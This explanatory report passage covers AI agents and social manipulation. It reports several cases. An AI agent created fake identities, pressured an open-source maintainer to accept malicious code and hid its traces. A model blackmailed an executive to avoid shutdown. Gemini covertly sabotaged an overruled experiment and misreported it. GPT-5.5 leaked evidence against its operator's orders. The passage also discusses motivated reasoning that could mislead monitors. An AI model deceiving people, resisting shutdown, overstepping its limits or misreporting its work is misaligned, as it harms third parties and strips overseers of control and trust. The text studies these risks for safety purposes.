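Collin had watched Jia Tan do good work for a long time, so sharing the load with a reliable volunteer was a sensible decision, and Jia Tan didn't need a brilliant argument to persuade him. Freund found the backdoor through a technical fault, so the false identity held up until the end. The attack mainly required more than two years of skilled work on a single project. If agents could do that work, the same attacker could pursue dozens of projects at once.

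### An AI agent tries something similar

In July 2026, an AI agent made a much cruder attempt on another open-source project. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of seven models on hacking challenges, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI identified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

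In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

The attempt failed after a bystander noticed something wrong. SC Media reports that he warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware, and that the agent then used a second account to try to discredit the bystander. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

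Like the XZ Utils operation, the agent used extra identities to pressure a maintainer, but it asked for trust before earning any. An agent that had first spent six months fixing bugs would probably have faced less scrutiny. Models can already do much of the necessary work, since North Korean operatives have used Claude to keep remote programming jobs. Nobody has shown that an agent can hold such a role for months without an operator while pursuing a hidden goal.

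### When avoiding suspicion matters more than persuasiveness

A little arithmetic shows how much one suspicious person can matter. Suppose an attacker approaches 50 people with critical access, has a 2% chance of success with each, and needs only one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

An attack that fails 98% of the time per person is therefore more likely than not to succeed against the group.

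Now suppose that the attacker approaches people in turn, each has a 5% chance of reporting the attempt, and the first report ends the campaign. For each person there are three possible outcomes: success (2%), a report (5%), or neither (93%). The campaign succeeds if a success comes before any report. The probability that this happens within 50 people is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) × (1 − 0.93⁵⁰) ≈ 28%

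The fraction is the share of decisive outcomes that are successes. The term in brackets is the chance that a decisive outcome occurs before the attacker runs out of targets. Adding more targets barely helps, because even an unlimited supply would raise the probability of success only to 2/7, or about 29%.

The table shows what happens when the two rates change. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of success per person | Chance of a report per person | Chance that the campaign succeeds |
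|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 64% |
| 2% | 1% | 52% |
| 2% | 5% | 28% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 4% | 5% | 44% |
| 4% | 15% | 21% |

Cutting the report rate from 5% to 1% helps the attacker more than doubling persuasiveness does. An agent that convinces twice as many people but provokes three times as many reports does worse than the original. An attacker whom nobody reports has a 64% chance of success. To match that, an attacker facing a 5% report rate would need to convince almost 9% of people, more than four times the share that the unreported attacker convinces.

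Real campaigns are more complicated. An agent could approach all 50 people at once, so that the first report comes too late to protect the others. But colleagues who all hear from friendly strangers in the same week may compare notes. The outcomes also may not be independent, because people in one organisation have had the same training. Suppose the agent's approach is equally likely to have a 4% chance of working on each person or no chance of working on anyone. The average chance per person is still 2%, but if nobody reports the agent, the chance of at least one success falls from 64% to about 44%.

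A report also has to reach somebody who acts on it. At the open-source project in July, a stranger could warn the maintainer because the proposed code was public. A laboratory technician who gets odd private messages might tell nobody, or tell a manager who does nothing. In the example, doubling the rate of effective reports cuts the attacker's chance of success from 28% to 17%, so giving people a simple way to report odd contacts could help as much as training them to resist.

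Most experiments count clicks or compliance and ignore what participants who don't click or comply do instead. One exception is the study by Francia and colleagues, in which fewer people said they would report emails when they contained more personal details.

The threat model for critical targets would change if an agent could hold a believable role for months while pursuing a hidden goal, without anyone raising the alarm. An organisation could test for this in an authorised exercise that its staff had agreed to in general terms. The test would demonstrate the capability if the agent got someone to grant it real privileges after weeks of contact and nobody reported it. Discovering that an agent had been running a trusted maintainer's account without an operator would also demonstrate it.

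### Does manipulation matter if agents can break in?

Befriending a system administrator is a slow way into a network if software can break in by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although the designers had not planted a way in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team could be much harder to attack.

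Even so, an attacker who only wants files from an ordinary company network may soon have little reason to manipulate anyone. In the earlier example, if 2% of approaches succeed and nobody reports them, an attacker would need to approach about 149 people for a 95% chance of at least one success. Spending a day's computing on attacking the network directly costs less and doesn't give 149 people the chance to become suspicious.

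Manipulation can still get things that a break-in can't. An official may know something that nobody has written down. A laboratory worker can open a locked freezer, and a manager can approve a payment that needs a second signature. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* describes a January 2024 case in Hong Kong in which a finance employee transferred about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a video conference with faked colleagues. The employee had the authority to move the money, so the fraudsters didn't need to defeat the payment system.

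Misuse of legitimate authority can also be harder to detect than stolen access. Collin might have noticed within days if a hacker had taken over his account and published strange code. But Jia Tan had legitimate access and published new versions, as Collin expected.

Hacking can also make manipulation easier. The Russian-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 threat report took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It suppressed read receipts so the victims wouldn't notice. The report doesn't describe the group using those conversations to befriend anyone, but an impostor could learn from them whom each official trusts and how they talk to each other. The attackers in the October 2026 Binance theft, described earlier, combined a sham job interview with technical intrusion.

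The July incident suggests that agents may turn to people when a technical solution seems impossible. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, which made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed. If companies use AI to fix weaknesses in their networks, their employees could again become the easier target.

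### Manipulation for an AI's own aims

So far the attacker has mostly been a person with a tool. An AI system that manipulated people for its own aims might try to get someone to delay its replacement, give it more access or ignore a warning, rather than hand over money or a password. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, the researcher Anna Gausen argues that influencing a person is a critical link in several other AI risks. Examples include a model's weights (the files needed to run it) leaving the developer's control and people losing control of an AI system.

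In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would act against the people they worked for by giving them control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and use this to avoid a shutdown. Claude threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors. Models from every major developer in the tests showed at least some willingness to take harmful actions of this kind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to descriptions of AI, reprints part of Anthropic's account of the tests.

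Blackmail is coercion under the definitions used earlier, because it relies on a threat. The tests are therefore evidence that a model may use private information against someone to protect itself, but not that it can win someone's trust over time. The researchers also designed the scenario to leave the models few good options, so the results don't show how often models would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

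Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In their own simulations, they found new problems, including models that helped a user conceal fraud or coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment that its team had decided to conduct. It secretly disabled the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it reported that the experiment had run successfully and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

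Ten of the twelve models in that scenario never sabotaged the work covertly, though most of them sometimes interfered but told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would produce failures, partly by adjusting this scenario against Gemini, so comparing the models isn't fair. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test. Still, the case shows a model deceiving its colleagues to get its way after they had overruled it.

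Unauthorised action can also be well intended. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 was working for a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. It helped him at first, then leaked the evidence to a lawyer and later warned investors, even though he had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but an operator who can't stop an agent from acting on its own judgement also can't stop it when that judgement is bad.

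The July incident is the most worrying evidence because it involved real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its own model's behaviour severe. The agent chose the targets and the deception, but probably not the ultimate goal, since it was apparently trying to complete the task that AISI had set.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulations that couldn't affect anyone outside them. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then resumed the original task. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling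 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. All the clearly invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported this claim. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the goal of finishing the task, but acknowledge that motives are hard to establish. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitoring system that reads it, because it gives the harmful plan an apparently good excuse.

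The team then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
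| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could get hurt.

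Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back for practical reasons, such as being unable to create an email account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model that was equally willing might have gone ahead. Ordinary barriers to fake accounts can also stop AI agents as well as human fraudsters.

This threat depends more on whether a model will deceive people for a purpose no operator gave it, and can hide this across many sessions, than on how persuasive it is. An agent that deceives a stranger to finish an assigned task may stop when the task ends, but one that keeps the same aim across tasks could spend months gaining the trust of the employees who supervise it and can change its permissions.

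An agent would have shown this capability if, in ordinary use and with its safeguards on, it deceived people for days to pursue a goal its operator didn't share, and hid this from the operator. Investigators would need complete logs to rule out human steering, which outsiders couldn't rule out in the matplotlib dispute. Realistic tests could give an earlier warning if a model kept cultivating a human colleague for its own purposes and showed no sign of suspecting a test.
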